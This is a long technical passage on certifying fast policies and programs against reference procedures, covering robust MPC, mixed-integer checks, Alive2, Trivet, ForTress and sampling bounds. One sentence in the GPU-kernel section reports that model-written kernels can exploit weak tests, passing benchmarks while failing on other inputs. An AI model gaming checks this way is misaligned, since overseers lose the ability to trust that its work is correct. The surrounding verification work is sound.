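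The unstable system x' = 2x + u shows how this works for ε = 0.01. Let the reference procedure push with -2x, clipped to [-0.99, 0.99] instead of [-1, 1], and start only from states in [-0.98, 0.98]. At x = 0.98 it pushes with -0.99, which leads to 0.97. A policy that is off by up to 0.01 reaches at most 0.98, which is still inside the range. From states closer to 0, the next state is closer to 0 as well. So every policy within 0.01 of this reference procedure keeps the state in [-0.98, 0.98] forever and the push in [-1, 1], and the checker doesn't have to know anything else about the policy. (Safety is not yet progress. At exactly 0.98, an error of 0.01 at every step would hold the state there.)

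In this system, allowing a tolerance of ε means shrinking the operating range by 2ε at each end, which leaves the states between -(1 - 2ε) and 1 - 2ε. If ε is above 1/3, even this smaller range isn't safe, because a single error at 0 can move the state out of it.

A robust MPC controller applies the same idea to its predictions. In the design that Alsmeier and colleagues use, planned pushes must stay at least ε inside their limits, and the state predicted n steps ahead must stay at least d_n inside its limits, with d_n from the formula above. The last predicted state must lie in a small region around the target where a simple backup controller can take over. Under some further conditions, including an upper limit on ε, an existing theorem guarantees recursive feasibility. This means that if the optimisation has a solution at the start of a run, it has one at every later step, so the controller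 always has a safe plan. The theorem also guarantees that the state settles near the target, and the smaller the disturbance, the closer it gets.

The growth of d_n can use up much of the available range. One of their examples is a simulated drone with L_x = 1.05, a tolerance of 3 newtons on a thrust between -30 and 30, and a plan of 30 steps. By the last tightened step, d_n is about 9.4, which reduces the permitted range of altitudes by 31% and the range of speeds by 37%. By the same formula, a plan of 47 steps would leave no permitted speeds. Tube MPC limits this growth by adding a correction that steers the actual state back towards the planned one, so the errors stay within a "tube" of constant width. For a nonlinear system, however, someone has to prove separately that the correction shrinks the errors.

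### Covering the states with data

Step 3 is the equivalence check. Earlier work tested the trained network on random states and applied Hoeffding's inequality, which leaves some chance that the conclusion is wrong. Alsmeier and colleagues derive the bound from the density of the training data instead.

Take any state x, and let x* be a training state at a distance of at most δ. Between x and x*, the controller's output changes by at most L_MPC δ and the network's by at most L_NN δ, where L_MPC and L_NN are their Lipschitz constants. At x* itself, the two differ by at most the largest training error, ε_D. Adding the three parts gives

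||r(x) - f(x)|| ≤ (L_MPC + L_NN) δ + ε_D.

The right-hand side is at most ε if δ ≤ (ε - ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN). For h and its reference procedure, both constants are 1 and the largest error is 0.2. Proving 0.25-equivalence this way therefore requires δ = 0.025, which takes 120 evenly spaced states in [-3, 3].

The number of states to label grows exponentially with the dimension. A grid with 32 points per dimension has about a million states in four dimensions and about a billion in six. At the reactor controller's average of 20.73 milliseconds per decision, labeling them would take about 6 hours in four dimensions and about 258 days in six. Steep controllers also require more states. The drone has only two state variables, but its controller has an estimated Lipschitz constant of about 20, and the method needed 1.2 million training states.

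Better training can reduce the number of states. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, trained a network to match both the controller's output and the slope of its response. On a simulated pendulum, this lowered the largest training error and the network's Lipschitz constant. Each reduction allows a larger δ, and in four dimensions, doubling δ cuts the number of states by a factor of 16.

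### The reactor experiment

The reactor from the introduction has four state variables, the concentrations of four chemicals, and each has to stay between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. The controller sets the concentration of one chemical in the feed, between 1 and 1.5. Alsmeier and colleagues chose ε = 0.05, a tenth of this range, and planned for a training error of at most 0.01. They estimated L_MPC at 3.15 and kept L_NN below 3.5 by shrinking the network's weights during training. These numbers give

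δ = (0.05 - 0.01)/(3.15 + 3.5) ≈ 0.006,

which is why they needed 6.4 million training states.

The trained network's largest error on those states was 0.0014. They then simulated 100 runs of 160 steps, with small random disturbances and some starting points near the edge of the safe region. Over these 16,000 decisions, the largest error was 0.00086, about 1/58 of the tolerance, and every run stayed within the limits on the state and the input.

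The main weakness is L_MPC, the controller's Lipschitz constant. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated it from the controller's slope at 10,000 states, and the steepest slope in a sample can be lower than the steepest slope overall. If the true constant were 5, the same data would guarantee only an error of at most about 0.052, even with the small training error they achieved. They also estimated the reactor's Lipschitz constants and the region in which the controller always finds a plan. The theorem is sound, but the reactor certificate depends on the accuracy of these estimates. For linear MPC, one can calculate L_MPC instead of estimating it, which removes the main weakness.

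A nonlinear MPC law can also jump, for example where the best way around an obstacle changes from left to right. The 2026 theorem allows states where the law isn't smooth if they form a set of zero volume, so a run with continuous random noise almost surely never lands on one. For each remaining state, the theorem requires a nearby training state in the same smooth region. According to the paper, dense data alone doesn't ensure this.

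However, these conditions can't hold where the controller's output makes a large jump. The network is continuous, so it gives nearly the same output just on either side of the jump. If it is within ε of the controller on both sides, the jump can be at most 2ε. A controller that switches from hard left to hard right therefore can't be certified this way for any useful tolerance.

### Solving for the largest error

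The coverage argument uses only the controller's outputs and its steepest slope. A mixed-integer solver can instead find the exact largest error, if both the network and the controller's optimisation can be encoded as constraints. The previous sections gave the encoding for a ReLU, and the encoding for an optimiser uses its optimality conditions.

In the running example, the reference procedure minimises (x + u)^2 with u between -1 and 1. At the minimum, either the slope of the objective is zero, or u is at a limit and would lower the objective further if it could cross that limit. A multiplier measures how hard the objective presses against each limit. It is λ_1 for the upper limit and λ_2 for the lower one, and it is zero if u isn't at that limit. With a_1 and a_2 each either 0 or 1, the conditions on [-3, 3] are:

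- 2(x + u) + λ_1 - λ_2 = 0
- 0 ≤ λ_1 ≤ 4a_1 and 0 ≤ 1 - u ≤ 2(1 - a_1)
- 0 ≤ λ_2 ≤ 4a_2 and 0 ≤ 1 + u ≤ 2(1 - a_2)

If a_2 = 1, the last line forces u = -1. If a_2 = 0, it forces λ_2 = 0. At x = 3 the only solution is u = -1 with λ_2 = 4. These constraints replace the optimiser, so the solver never has to run it. Instead, the solver looks for the state where the u that satisfies the constraints differs most from the network's output.

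Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, show that this works for every MPC problem with linear dynamics, linear constraints and a strictly convex quadratic cost, which has exactly one minimum. They tested it on a power converter whose state variables are current and voltage. They designed a tube MPC controller that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in its input, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on 5,000 of the controller's decisions. The solver found that the network's largest error was 0.073. Since this is below 0.1, the network keeps the converter within its limits and brings it close to the target, where a simple linear controller takes over.

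The proof doesn't depend on the training set, so the set had 5,000 states instead of millions. In the worst case, however, the time the proof takes grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs and the number of constraints in the MPC problem, and each predicted step adds a set of constraints. The encoding also doesn't cover nonlinear controllers like the reactor's.

### Comparing costs instead of outputs

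A network can also be safe despite large errors. Schwan and colleagues trained a second network for the converter to approximate an ordinary MPC controller with no built-in tolerance. The network's largest error was 0.24 on an input that ranges from 0 to 1, but they still proved that it stabilises the converter.

This proof compares costs. Let V(x) be the lowest cost that any plan can achieve from state x. Suppose that some plan starts with the network's action and costs c more than V(x). After that first action, the rest of the plan is still available, and the backup controller can add one more step at the end. The cost of the first step is now in the past, so

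V(x') ≤ V(x) + c - (cost of the first step).

If c is always smaller than the cost of the first step, V falls at every step until the system reaches the target. Control engineers call a quantity like V a Lyapunov function. It is like the height of a ball rolling down into a bowl.

Schwan and colleagues used a solver to search for states where V does not decrease. This is harder than finding the largest error because the objective is quadratic and not convex. The method proves stability only on a region around the target, and their lower estimate of that region was very small. But on a standard test system, it verified networks that an older method could not. The older method, based on the error's size and Lipschitz constant, required an error below 0.001, which none of the trained networks achieved. The converter network ran on a cheap microcontroller, taking at most 27.5 microseconds per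 decision, and the physical converter settled in 2.33 milliseconds without exceeding its limits.

*Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Margellos and Cannon, 2026) extends the cost argument to nonlinear systems. The plan may cost slightly too much, by an amount β, even at the target. The inequality then becomes V(x') ≤ ρV(x) + β for some ρ below 1, and V settles at or below β/(1 - ρ). For example, this bound is 0.1 when ρ = 0.9 and β = 0.01. The system may never quite reach the target, but it stays near it.

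The argument depends on a plan that respects every constraint, and networks often fail to produce one. In a simulation of two connected water tanks, only 38.56% of the network's plans were feasible, even though Wang and colleagues tested it on the states it was trained on. They repaired each plan by replacing the nonlinear dynamics with a linear approximation around that plan, solving the resulting convex problem, and repeating this up to ten times. This raised the feasible share to 99.92%. The network took 0.04 milliseconds alone and 1.33 milliseconds with the repair, while the original solver took 140 milliseconds.

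Their stability certificate is still incomplete. They divide the states into small regions and compute an upper bound on the excess cost in each. Part of that bound comes from 165 random samples per region, which give 99% confidence that it holds for at least 95% of the region. The stability theorem requires the bound to hold at every state, and they acknowledge that the probabilistic version doesn't establish this. The 99% confidence also applies to each region separately, so with hundreds of regions, some of the bounds may well be wrong.

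### Checking plans during the run

A run-time check avoids the need for a proof over all states. The network proposes a whole plan, and the software simulates it before using it. If the plan keeps to the limits and ends in the region where the backup controller works, the software carries out its first action. If not, it carries out the next action of the last plan that passed. That plan still leads to the backup region, so a safe action is always available as long as the model is accurate. Requiring each accepted plan to lower the cost adds stability, as described above.

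The simulation needs no optimisation, but Wang and colleagues point out that methods that revert to a backup plan need a feasible initial plan, and finding one may require solving the original problem. A network that often fails the check is also of little use, because the system then mostly follows old plans.

For a linear system and a small network, the mixed-integer method is the best choice because it gives an exact result and uses no estimated constants. Coverage works for nonlinear systems with a few state variables, if somebody can prove an upper bound on the controller's Lipschitz constant. For larger nonlinear systems, checking plans during the run currently looks like the only practical option.

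### From disagreement to lost return

Many sequential tasks involve discrete choices, such as which door to open, rather than a push whose error can be measured. In these tasks, we can measure how often the fast policy f disagrees with the reference procedure r. The performance-difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002, relates this rate to the difference in return.

Suppose a reward after t steps counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Let V_f(s) be the fast policy's average return from state s, and let Q_f(s, a) be its average return if it takes action a first and then follows the policy. The advantage of a, A_f(s, a) = Q_f(s, a) - V_f(s), is how much the policy would gain on average by taking action a once in state s.

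Now let the reference procedure make the first t decisions of a run and the fast policy all the rest. With t = 0, the average return is J(f). As t grows, it approaches J(r). Raising t by one changes a single decision, the one at step t, and so changes the return by γ^t times the average of A_f(s_t, r(s_t)). Adding up all these changes gives the lemma:

J(r) - J(f) = Σ_t γ^t E[A_f(s_t, r(s_t))],

where E is the average over the states that the reference procedure reaches at step t.

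Wherever the two policies agree, the advantage is zero, because the fast policy gains nothing from an action it would take anyway. So only disagreements count. If every reward lies between -R and R, all returns lie between -R/(1 - γ) and R/(1 - γ), and an advantage is at most 2R/(1 - γ). The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1 - γ). If the policies disagree on a share p of the states that the reference procedure visits, weighted by γ^t, then

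J(r) - J(f) ≤ 2Rp/(1 - γ)^2.

In an example with γ = 0.99, a car earns 1 point per step and meets an obstacle with probability 0.001 at each step. The reference procedure brakes and continues. The fast policy acts identically except that it doesn't brake, so it crashes and earns nothing from then on. The reference procedure's return is 100 and the fast policy's is about 90.9, so disagreeing on one state in a thousand reduces the return by about 9%. The lemma gives the same loss, because braking at an obstacle would raise the fast policy's return from that point by about 91 points, and 0.001 × 91/(1 - 0.99) = 9.1. The general bound on the loss is 20. If the fast policy had swerved safely instead of crashing, p would be the same and the loss would be zero.

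Return is an average, so a small loss of return can hide a rare disaster. A simpler argument works for safety. If both policies face the same random events, their runs are identical until the first disagreement. If they disagree with probability at most p at each step of the reference procedure's run, then a run of T steps contains a disagreement with probability at most pT. With p = 0.001 and T = 100, the fast policy's crash rate can therefore exceed the reference procedure's by at most 10 percentage points. For the car, the true figure is 9.5 percentage points.

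### A certificate for a Prolog program

The general bound is often too loose to be useful. No policy can lose more than 2R/(1 - γ), so the bound is informative only when p is below 1 - γ, which is 1% for γ = 0.99. At that γ, guaranteeing a loss of at most R, the size of a single large reward, would require p to be below 1 in 20,000.

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) computes a tighter certificate by using the actual advantage at each disagreement instead of the largest possible one. The reference procedure is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, restricted to its most probable action in each state. The fast policy is a list of rules in the logic-programming language Prolog, and the program applies the first rule that fits. A typical rule is to move in direction D if D leads to the key.

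In the main test, the player must fetch a key in one room and unlock a door to reach a goal in another. The game has 16,944 reachable states, few enough to compare the network and the rules on every one. One set of linear equations gives the rules' return from each state, and another gives how often the network visits each state. The certificate is the sum of the absolute advantages over all disagreements, weighted by these visit frequencies and divided by 1 - γ. In all 15 training runs, it was small enough to be informative, and it was tighter than the general bound by a median factor of about 13,700.

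That factor mostly reflects how loose the general bound is. The two sets of equations are also enough to calculate J(r) - J(f) exactly, so a bound is unnecessary in a game of this size. The certificate is more useful for diagnosis, because it shows which disagreements do the most harm.

Garrido-Merchán then edits the rules and keeps an edit only if it raises the exact return. The edited programs reached the best possible return in every run. When the network had only limited training, they outscored it in all 15 runs, by 0.1 on average. These are good results, but Garrido-Merchán deliberately gives up equivalence to get them. An edited program may disagree with the network wherever the network is wrong, and the certificate then measures the improvement.

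The tighter certificate becomes nearly as loose as the general bound when the disagreements fall on states where a single wrong action ruins the run, as in the car example, because the actual advantages then approach the largest possible ones. It also requires an exact model of the task and a list of all reachable states. Without these, one has to estimate returns from sample runs, and the result holds only with some level of confidence.

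For continuous inputs, such as positions and speeds, the rules compare each input with fixed thresholds. Garrido-Merchán proves that with B intervals per input, the smallest achievable disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/B. But if the network's decision depends on a slanted boundary across d inputs, the number of rules grows at least in proportion to B^(d-1). With six inputs, halving the disagreement by doubling B can take 32 times as many rules.

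## Checking each output by translation validation

A compiler or a language model can also write the fast policy as a program. Proving that such a translator is always correct is usually infeasible, so translation validation instead checks each program it produces against its source. In this section, the source is the reference procedure, and the translator's output, called the target, is the fast policy.

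Checking an MPC plan before using it follows the same idea, but that check only has to cover one state, whereas a check on a program has to cover every input the program may receive.

### From compilers to Alive2

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed translation validation in their 1998 paper *Translation Validation*. In 2000, Necula applied it to an optimising compiler by comparing programs before and after each optimisation pass. The alternative is a verified compiler, such as CompCert for C, which comes with a proof that it preserves the meaning of every program it compiles. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, point out that such a proof takes a great deal of labour and applies to only one language and one compiler.

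The LLVM compiler framework has about 2.6 million lines of code, and Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) call a full proof of its correctness impractical. Their tool, Alive2, compares two versions of a function in LLVM's intermediate representation, the language in which the compiler does most of its optimising. It needs no changes to LLVM and no information about how the compiler got from one version to the other.

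Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests and reported 47 new bugs, even though the compiler was passing those tests at the time. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that the tests are coarse. For example, a test of whether the compiler turns a division into a bit shift might only check that the output contains a shift instruction. Alive2 ignores the expected output and checks whether the optimised code can give a wrong answer.

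### One check, step by step

Suppose a compiler replaces (x*2)/2 with x, where x is an 8-bit unsigned integer (0 to 255). The computer subtracts 256 from any result above 255, which is called wrapping around. For x = 200, doubling gives 400, which wraps to 144. The source then halves this and returns 72, while the target returns 200.

Alive2 would find this in three steps:

1. Translate both programs into formulas. Each value becomes a pair: a number, and a flag that is true if the value is poison (LLVM's marker for an ill-defined result). Another flag records whether the program has run into undefined behaviour.
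2. Add a formula for a violation of refinement, the relation that lets the target do anything where the source is undefined but requires it to keep every well-defined result.
3. Ask an SMT solver for an input that satisfies all the formulas. Any such input is a counterexample. If none exists, the target refines the source.

The solver works with individual bits, a technique called bit-blasting. It represents x as eight bits, x7 to x0, with x7 worth 128. Doubling moves every bit one place to the left and drops x7. Halving moves the bits back and puts a 0 in the leftmost position. So the source returns 0, x6, ..., x0 and the target returns x7, x6, ..., x0. The two differ exactly when x7 is 1, so every x from 128 to 255 is a counterexample.

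Now suppose the multiplication carries LLVM's "no unsigned wrap" flag, which makes its result poison on overflow. Doubling overflows exactly when x7 = 1. A violation now requires that the source not be poison, which means x7 = 0, and that the two outputs differ, which means x7 = 1. No input satisfies both, so the replacement is valid.

| x | Source, wrapping | Source, overflow undefined | Target |
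|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 127 | 127 | 127 | 127 |
| 128 | 0 | poison | 128 |
| 200 | 72 | poison | 200 |

The opposite replacement, of x with the flagged (x*2)/2, is invalid because at x = 200 it turns a well-defined value into poison. The programming language's rules determine which version applies. In C, unsigned numbers wrap and signed overflow is undefined, so a compiler may simplify (x*2)/2 to x for signed integers but not for unsigned ones.

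One could also check this example by trying all 256 inputs. A function with two 64-bit inputs has 2^128 combinations, which is too many to try, so Alive2 uses a solver.

### Loops and time-outs

A loop may run any number of times but a formula has a fixed size, so Alive2 unrolls each loop, writing out its body a fixed number of times, and ignores runs that need more iterations. The version Lopes and Regehr describe unrolls loops once.

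Unrolling a loop only a fixed number of times can hide errors. Suppose a translator replaces a loop that doubles x n times, returning x·2^n, with x + n·x. Both give x for n = 0 and 2x for n = 1. At n = 2 the source gives 4x and the target gives 3x, but a checker that unrolls the loop once does not check that case.

Alive2 can accept a false claim because it unrolls loops and simplifies how it treats partly undefined values, though its developers expect the simplification to hide few bugs. It is therefore not sound in the sense defined earlier. When Lopes and colleagues write that they "err on the side of soundness", they mean that Alive2 should avoid false alarms. When a pair of functions passes, the tool prints the suitably cautious message "Transformation seems to be correct!" Alive2 also checks one function at a time, so it can't validate an optimisation that moves code from one function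 into another.

The solver may also run out of time. Lopes and Regehr list floating-point operations, divisions of wide integers and complicated memory accesses as the usual causes. In an example from Liao and colleagues, the target replaces the test (x/y)*y ≤ x with "true". This is correct because unsigned division rounds down, so multiplying the result by y can't give more than x. But bit-blasting turns the division and multiplication into large circuits in which this argument is hard to find, and Alive2 reached no answer for 32-bit numbers in two hours.

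A time-out is not evidence for or against equivalence, so the safe response is to keep the source program. This loses one optimisation but keeps the program correct.

### Proofs written by a language model

Liao and colleagues use a language model to find the arguments that solvers miss. Their tool, Trivet, checks LLVM rewrites in the proof assistant Lean. An ordinary program first writes the theorem that the target refines the source. It then splits the theorem into cases and proves the routine ones, such as those in which the source has undefined behaviour. The language model, GPT-5.5, tries to prove the remaining cases and receives Lean's error messages when a proof fails. In parallel, the model proposes up to five counterexamples per rewrite, which Lean also checks.

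For the overflow example, the main step left to prove would be that if 2x is less than 2^w, where w is the number of bits, then half of 2x is x. The argument is the same for every w from 2 upwards. Trivet can prove such a statement for all widths at once, whereas Alive2 has to check each width separately.

Lean's kernel rejects incorrect proofs, but the model could still prove a different statement from the one it was given. Trivet therefore accepts a proof only if the theorem and both programs are unchanged, the proof has no gaps, and it uses only Lean's standard axioms.

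Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 rewrites, half of them valid, with a limit of two hours each. Trivet settled 147 of them.

| Rewrites | Cases | Settled by Trivet | Settled by Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop, fixed width, valid | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| No loop, fixed width, invalid | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| No loop, any width, valid | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
| No loop, any width, invalid | 30 | 30 | Not supported |
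| Loop, valid | 14 | 14 | Not run |
| Loop, invalid | 14 | 13 | Not run |

The comparison between Trivet and Alive2 depends on how Liao and colleagues chose the cases. Alive2 settles half of the fixed-width rewrites within ten seconds, and the other half are hard for solvers. On the 15 easy valid rewrites, Alive2 took less than a second each and Trivet took a median of 463 seconds. Since the tools have different strengths, it would make sense to run Alive2 first and use Trivet only on the rewrites where Alive2 times out.

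Trivet proves loops correct by induction, which covers any number of iterations. In one example, the source divides n by a, then repeatedly subtracts b from the result and counts the subtractions. The target computes n/(a*b). Both round down when dividing. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the source starts from 33 and can subtract 4 eight times. The target divides 100 by 12 and also gets 8.

The language model has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that stays true after every iteration. Let q be the number of subtractions so far and x what is left. The invariant is that q plus x/b, rounded down, equals the target's answer. At the start this is 0 + 8. Each subtraction raises q by one and lowers x/b by one, so the sum stays at 8. When x is less than b, x/b rounds down to zero and q is the answer.

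The rewrite that Trivet failed to settle replaces a loop that adds up n copies of x with x*n. This is correct for all ordinary numbers, but if n is 0 and x is poison, the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. The model didn't find this counterexample in five attempts, and Trivet correctly reported no verdict.

Trivet handles only integer instructions, without memory access or floating-point numbers. Loops in the source must have a simple standard form, and the target must have no loops. These limits exclude most of the code that runs a neural network, which does floating-point arithmetic on large arrays.

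### One output or a reusable rule

A certificate for one translation doesn't cover the next one. If a translator keeps making the same kind of change, proving a general rule can save work. A rule consists of a pattern, a condition for using it, and a replacement. Its proof has to cover every program that fits the pattern and the condition, and every input to those programs. For example, validating the replacement of (x*2)/2 by x doesn't justify replacing (x*c)/c by x for other values of c. If overflow is undefined, the general rule does hold, even for c = 0, because the source then divides by zero and the target may do anything.

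*No More Translation at Runtime* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns validated outputs into rules. The system translates machine code for x86-64 processors, the usual kind in PCs, into code for ARM processors. It splits the program into short, branch-free snippets, and GPT-4 translates each one. A symbolic execution tool then runs the original and translated snippets on symbols instead of numbers, so each register ends up holding a formula in the starting values. The solver looks for starting values that make corresponding formulas differ. If it finds any, GPT-4 receives the result and tries again, for up to five rounds.

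The system then replaces the registers and constants in a validated snippet with placeholders and reuses the translation wherever the same form appears. Liu and colleagues justify this by observing that snippets of the same form often translate into the same sequence of instructions, but this doesn't prove that the translation is correct for every constant. For example, x + x is a correct translation of x*2 but not of x*3. A cautious system would rerun the solver for each new constant or prove the rule for all constants at once.

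Correct snippets must also form a correct program when the system joins them. Liu and colleagues assume that snippets affect each other only in ways their analysis tracks, which rules out programs that modify their own code. Calls to external libraries need extra conversion code because the two kinds of processor pass arguments differently.

In *ForTress*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to prove the translation rules themselves correct. Their system translates scientific programs from Fortran to Python. A language model proposes the rules, and an ordinary program applies them, so the same Fortran code always becomes the same Python code. If no rule fits, the program prompts the model for a new one.

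One of the model's rules translated Fortran's rounding function, ANINT, into the rounding function of NumPy, a Python library. The two agree on most inputs, but Fortran rounds 2.5 to 3, while NumPy rounds halves to the nearest even number and returns 2. In a widely used materials-science program, this difference changed three results from -4 to 4. The model used the input 2.5 to prove in Lean that the rule was wrong. After a repair, it proved that the new rounding formula matches Fortran's for every real number.

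Dai and colleagues divide what must be proved about ForTress's 193 rules into 188 audit records. Of these, 121 have a Lean proof, 25 concern behaviour that the Lean models don't cover or that depends on user-supplied settings, and 42 are unfinished.

Of the 121 proofs, 41 need extra conditions that the rule doesn't guarantee. For example, the array slice a(1:-1) is empty in Fortran, but Python counts negative positions from the end of the array, so the translated slice may contain elements. The proof for this rule assumes that the slice stays within the array, which something other than the rule has to enforce. That leaves 80 records, or 43%, with a proof that needs no extra conditions.

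Other parts of the evidence for ForTress are tests or human judgement:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A rule keeps the meaning of the code, in exact arithmetic | Lean proof, for 121 of 188 records |
| The Lean models describe Fortran and Python correctly | Human review, supported by tests |
| Each theorem describes the rule that the translator runs | Human review |
| Fortran and Python outputs match bit for bit | Tests on benchmark inputs |

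The tests covered 17 benchmarks from 15 scientific programs. ForTress translated 1,015 of the 1,021 routines the benchmarks reached, and every output matched. For two of the programs, the outputs matched fully only with memory filled with zeros first, because the Fortran originals read values they had never set.

The tests are essential because the Lean models use exact numbers. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also suggested translating ANINT by adding 0.5 and rounding down. This is correct for non-negative real numbers, so one could prove it in exact arithmetic. But in double precision it turns 0.49999999999999994 into 1, because the computer rounds the sum up to 1 before rounding down. ForTress combines a proof that ignores floating-point rounding with tests that include it but cover only some inputs, so it can miss an error like this one.

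### GPU kernels and smart contracts

In *The New Compiler Stack*, a survey of 159 studies, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that any workflow in which a language model directly modifies code needs a matching validation step. They contrast this with systems where the model only picks from a list of valid compiler passes, so any valid choice gives a valid result. These systems are safer, but they can't discover an optimisation that isn't on the list.

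GPU kernels are an obvious use for translation validation. They are small programs that run on many threads of a graphics processor. A faster kernel saves a lot of money when a company runs it constantly, and the slower PyTorch version provides a specification. The usual check compares outputs on sample inputs. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) cites evidence that model-written kernels can exploit weaknesses in such tests, looking correct and fast on the benchmark but failing on other inputs.

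In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) present Volta, which they describe as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. They used it to verify matrix multiplications, convolutions and attention mechanisms optimised by people, compilers and language models. They prove that Volta is sound, and that it is complete for a defined class of kernels.

Volta compares one kernel with another over the real numbers. *LARK* (2026) compares a kernel with the PyTorch module that defines the task, and it produces a Lean proof that the two are equivalent in exact arithmetic and that the kernel stops, causes no faults and has no data races. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location at the same time and at least one writes to it, so the result can depend on which comes first. Tests can easily miss a race because the threads may run in a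 harmless order every time.

Real-number proofs have the same weakness here as in ForTress. In exact arithmetic, subtracting the largest score from every score does not change the output of softmax. For scores of 100 and 99, the output is about 0.73 and 0.27 with or without the subtraction. In single precision, the version without the subtraction returns an error value because e^100 is too large to store. A proof over real numbers would still show that the two versions are equivalent. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* therefore uses floating-point values in its Lean proofs, under explicit assumptions. It reports finding faulty kernels that pass both ordinary tests and checks based on real numbers or integers.

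Requiring strict equality would reject many good kernels, because the order of additions affects rounding. For most kernels, the most useful certificate would be epsilon-equivalence in floating-point arithmetic.

Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou give the most detailed figures on certifying whole programs this way. They work with smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain and often control large sums of money. A compiler turns each contract into bytecode, the instructions the blockchain executes. Language-model agents, given no information about how the compiler works, wrote Lean proofs that the bytecode refines a readable specification.

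The agents completed proofs for 35 real contracts, compiled with various compiler versions and optimiser settings. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou recorded the effort for nine of the larger contracts, which total 8,229 lines of source code. Writing and testing the specification took one to five hours per contract, and the proof took another 6 to 35 hours. Four of the nine proofs needed only the initial prompt, and the others needed a few human inputs. In two cases, work on the specification exposed a known compiler bug.

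These contracts are small, since Ethereum limits each one to 24 kilobytes, and they run in an environment with an existing formal model. The refinement relation used in the proofs puts no constraints on runs that use up their gas, the fee Ethereum charges for every instruction. It also ignores the event records that contracts write for other software to read. Even so, the contracts are complete programs in real use, while the Trivet rewrites are fragments of a few instructions.

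### What remains to be trusted

Every check in this section depends on a semantics, a mathematical description of what each instruction does. If the description is wrong, a valid proof can certify an incorrect program. Lopes and colleagues found that LLVM's documentation was vague about how the "select" instruction, which picks one of two values, treats poison. They count at least five possible readings, and different parts of the compiler were using several of them. Each part could be correct under its own reading, but together they produced wrong programs. The remedy was to get LLVM's developers to agree on one reading and then fix the documentation and the code.

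The evidence that a semantics is correct is usually a set of tests. The Ethereum model passes every official conformance test for the version it describes. This is good evidence, but the tests don't cover every case. The code that translates programs into formulas can also have bugs.

| Tool | What one has to trust |
|---|---|
| Alive2 | Its model of LLVM, the code that writes the formulas, the solver, and the loop bound |
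| Trivet | The Lean model of LLVM, the conversion of programs into it, and Lean's kernel |
| ForTress | The Lean models of Fortran and Python, the human review, Lean's kernel, and the tests for rounding |
| The Ethereum proofs | The Lean model of Ethereum, Lean's kernel, and Lean's compiler |

Lean's compiler is in the last row because some calculations on long strings of bytes are too large for the kernel. These calculations run as compiled code instead, and the proofs use the results as axioms.

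None of the tools requires trust in the language model's proofs, which is the main advantage of this approach. But the model can still introduce errors when it helps write the semantics or the theorem, as it does in ForTress. Dai and colleagues therefore had experts review both, which took about one person-week.

### When a check is worth its cost

If the only aim is to save computing time, one can calculate when a check pays off. Let C be the time the check takes, and let s be the time that the target saves each time it runs. If a share q of checks succeed, then after N runs the average saving is qNs, so the check pays off when

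N > C/(qs).

Trivet took 684 seconds on average to validate a loop-free rewrite. With q = 1, a rewrite that saves a nanosecond has to run 684 billion times to recover the validation time. This is realistic for a rewrite in a compiler that millions of programs use. A rewrite that saves a second in a script that runs once a day would need almost two years to recover it.

Validation makes no sense for a program with a single known input, because running the source once gives the right answer. It also makes no sense if the program will change before it has run N times. Proving a rule spreads the work over every place that uses the rule. In the ForTress experiments, translation with rules and proofs cost an estimated $960 in model fees, compared with $1,721 when the model translated each program directly. These figures don't include the week of expert review.

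Programs are often translated for reasons other than saving time. A program for x86-64 can't run directly on an ARM processor, and a research group may move from Fortran to Python because its other tools are in Python. One should then weigh the time and effort of the check against the harm an undetected error could do. For a smart contract, whose bytecode nobody can change after deployment, 35 hours of proof time may well be worthwhile.

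## What can be certified from samples

Customers who use a language model over the internet can run it but can't inspect it, and there are too many possible inputs to try them all, so they have to rely on random sampling. A disagreement can be any violation of the chosen relation, such as a different top-ranked action or an error above ε.

### A thousand agreements

Suppose the inputs come from a fixed distribution and the two procedures disagree on an unknown share p of them. One random input shows agreement with probability 1 - p, and n independent inputs all show agreement with probability (1 - p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest disagreement rate that is still plausible after n agreements in a row:

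(1 - p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is about -3. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6.

After 1,000 consecutive agreements, the disagreement rate may still be 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million calls. Certifying a rate of at most one in a million takes about three million consecutive agreements.

The 95% confidence level means that if the disagreement rate p is above 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 will contain at least one disagreement at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that p is below 0.3%. That probability would also depend on how plausible each rate was before the test.

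A faulty policy can also satisfy the bound. In the running example, a network that goes wrong only above x = 2.99 disagrees with the reference on 1/600 of the domain, or 0.17%. A thousand agreements would correctly certify a disagreement rate of at most 0.3% for this network. Ruling out a rate of 1/600 takes about 1,800 samples, all of them agreements.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality handles samples with any number of disagreements. If the observed rate in n independent samples is q, then for any margin t,

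P(p - q ≥ t) ≤ e^(-2nt^2).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = √(ln 20/(2n)), which is 3.9 percentage points for n = 1,000. An exact calculation instead solves for the rate p at which the chance of seeing no more disagreements than were observed is 5%. The table compares the upper limits on p from the two methods at 95% confidence.

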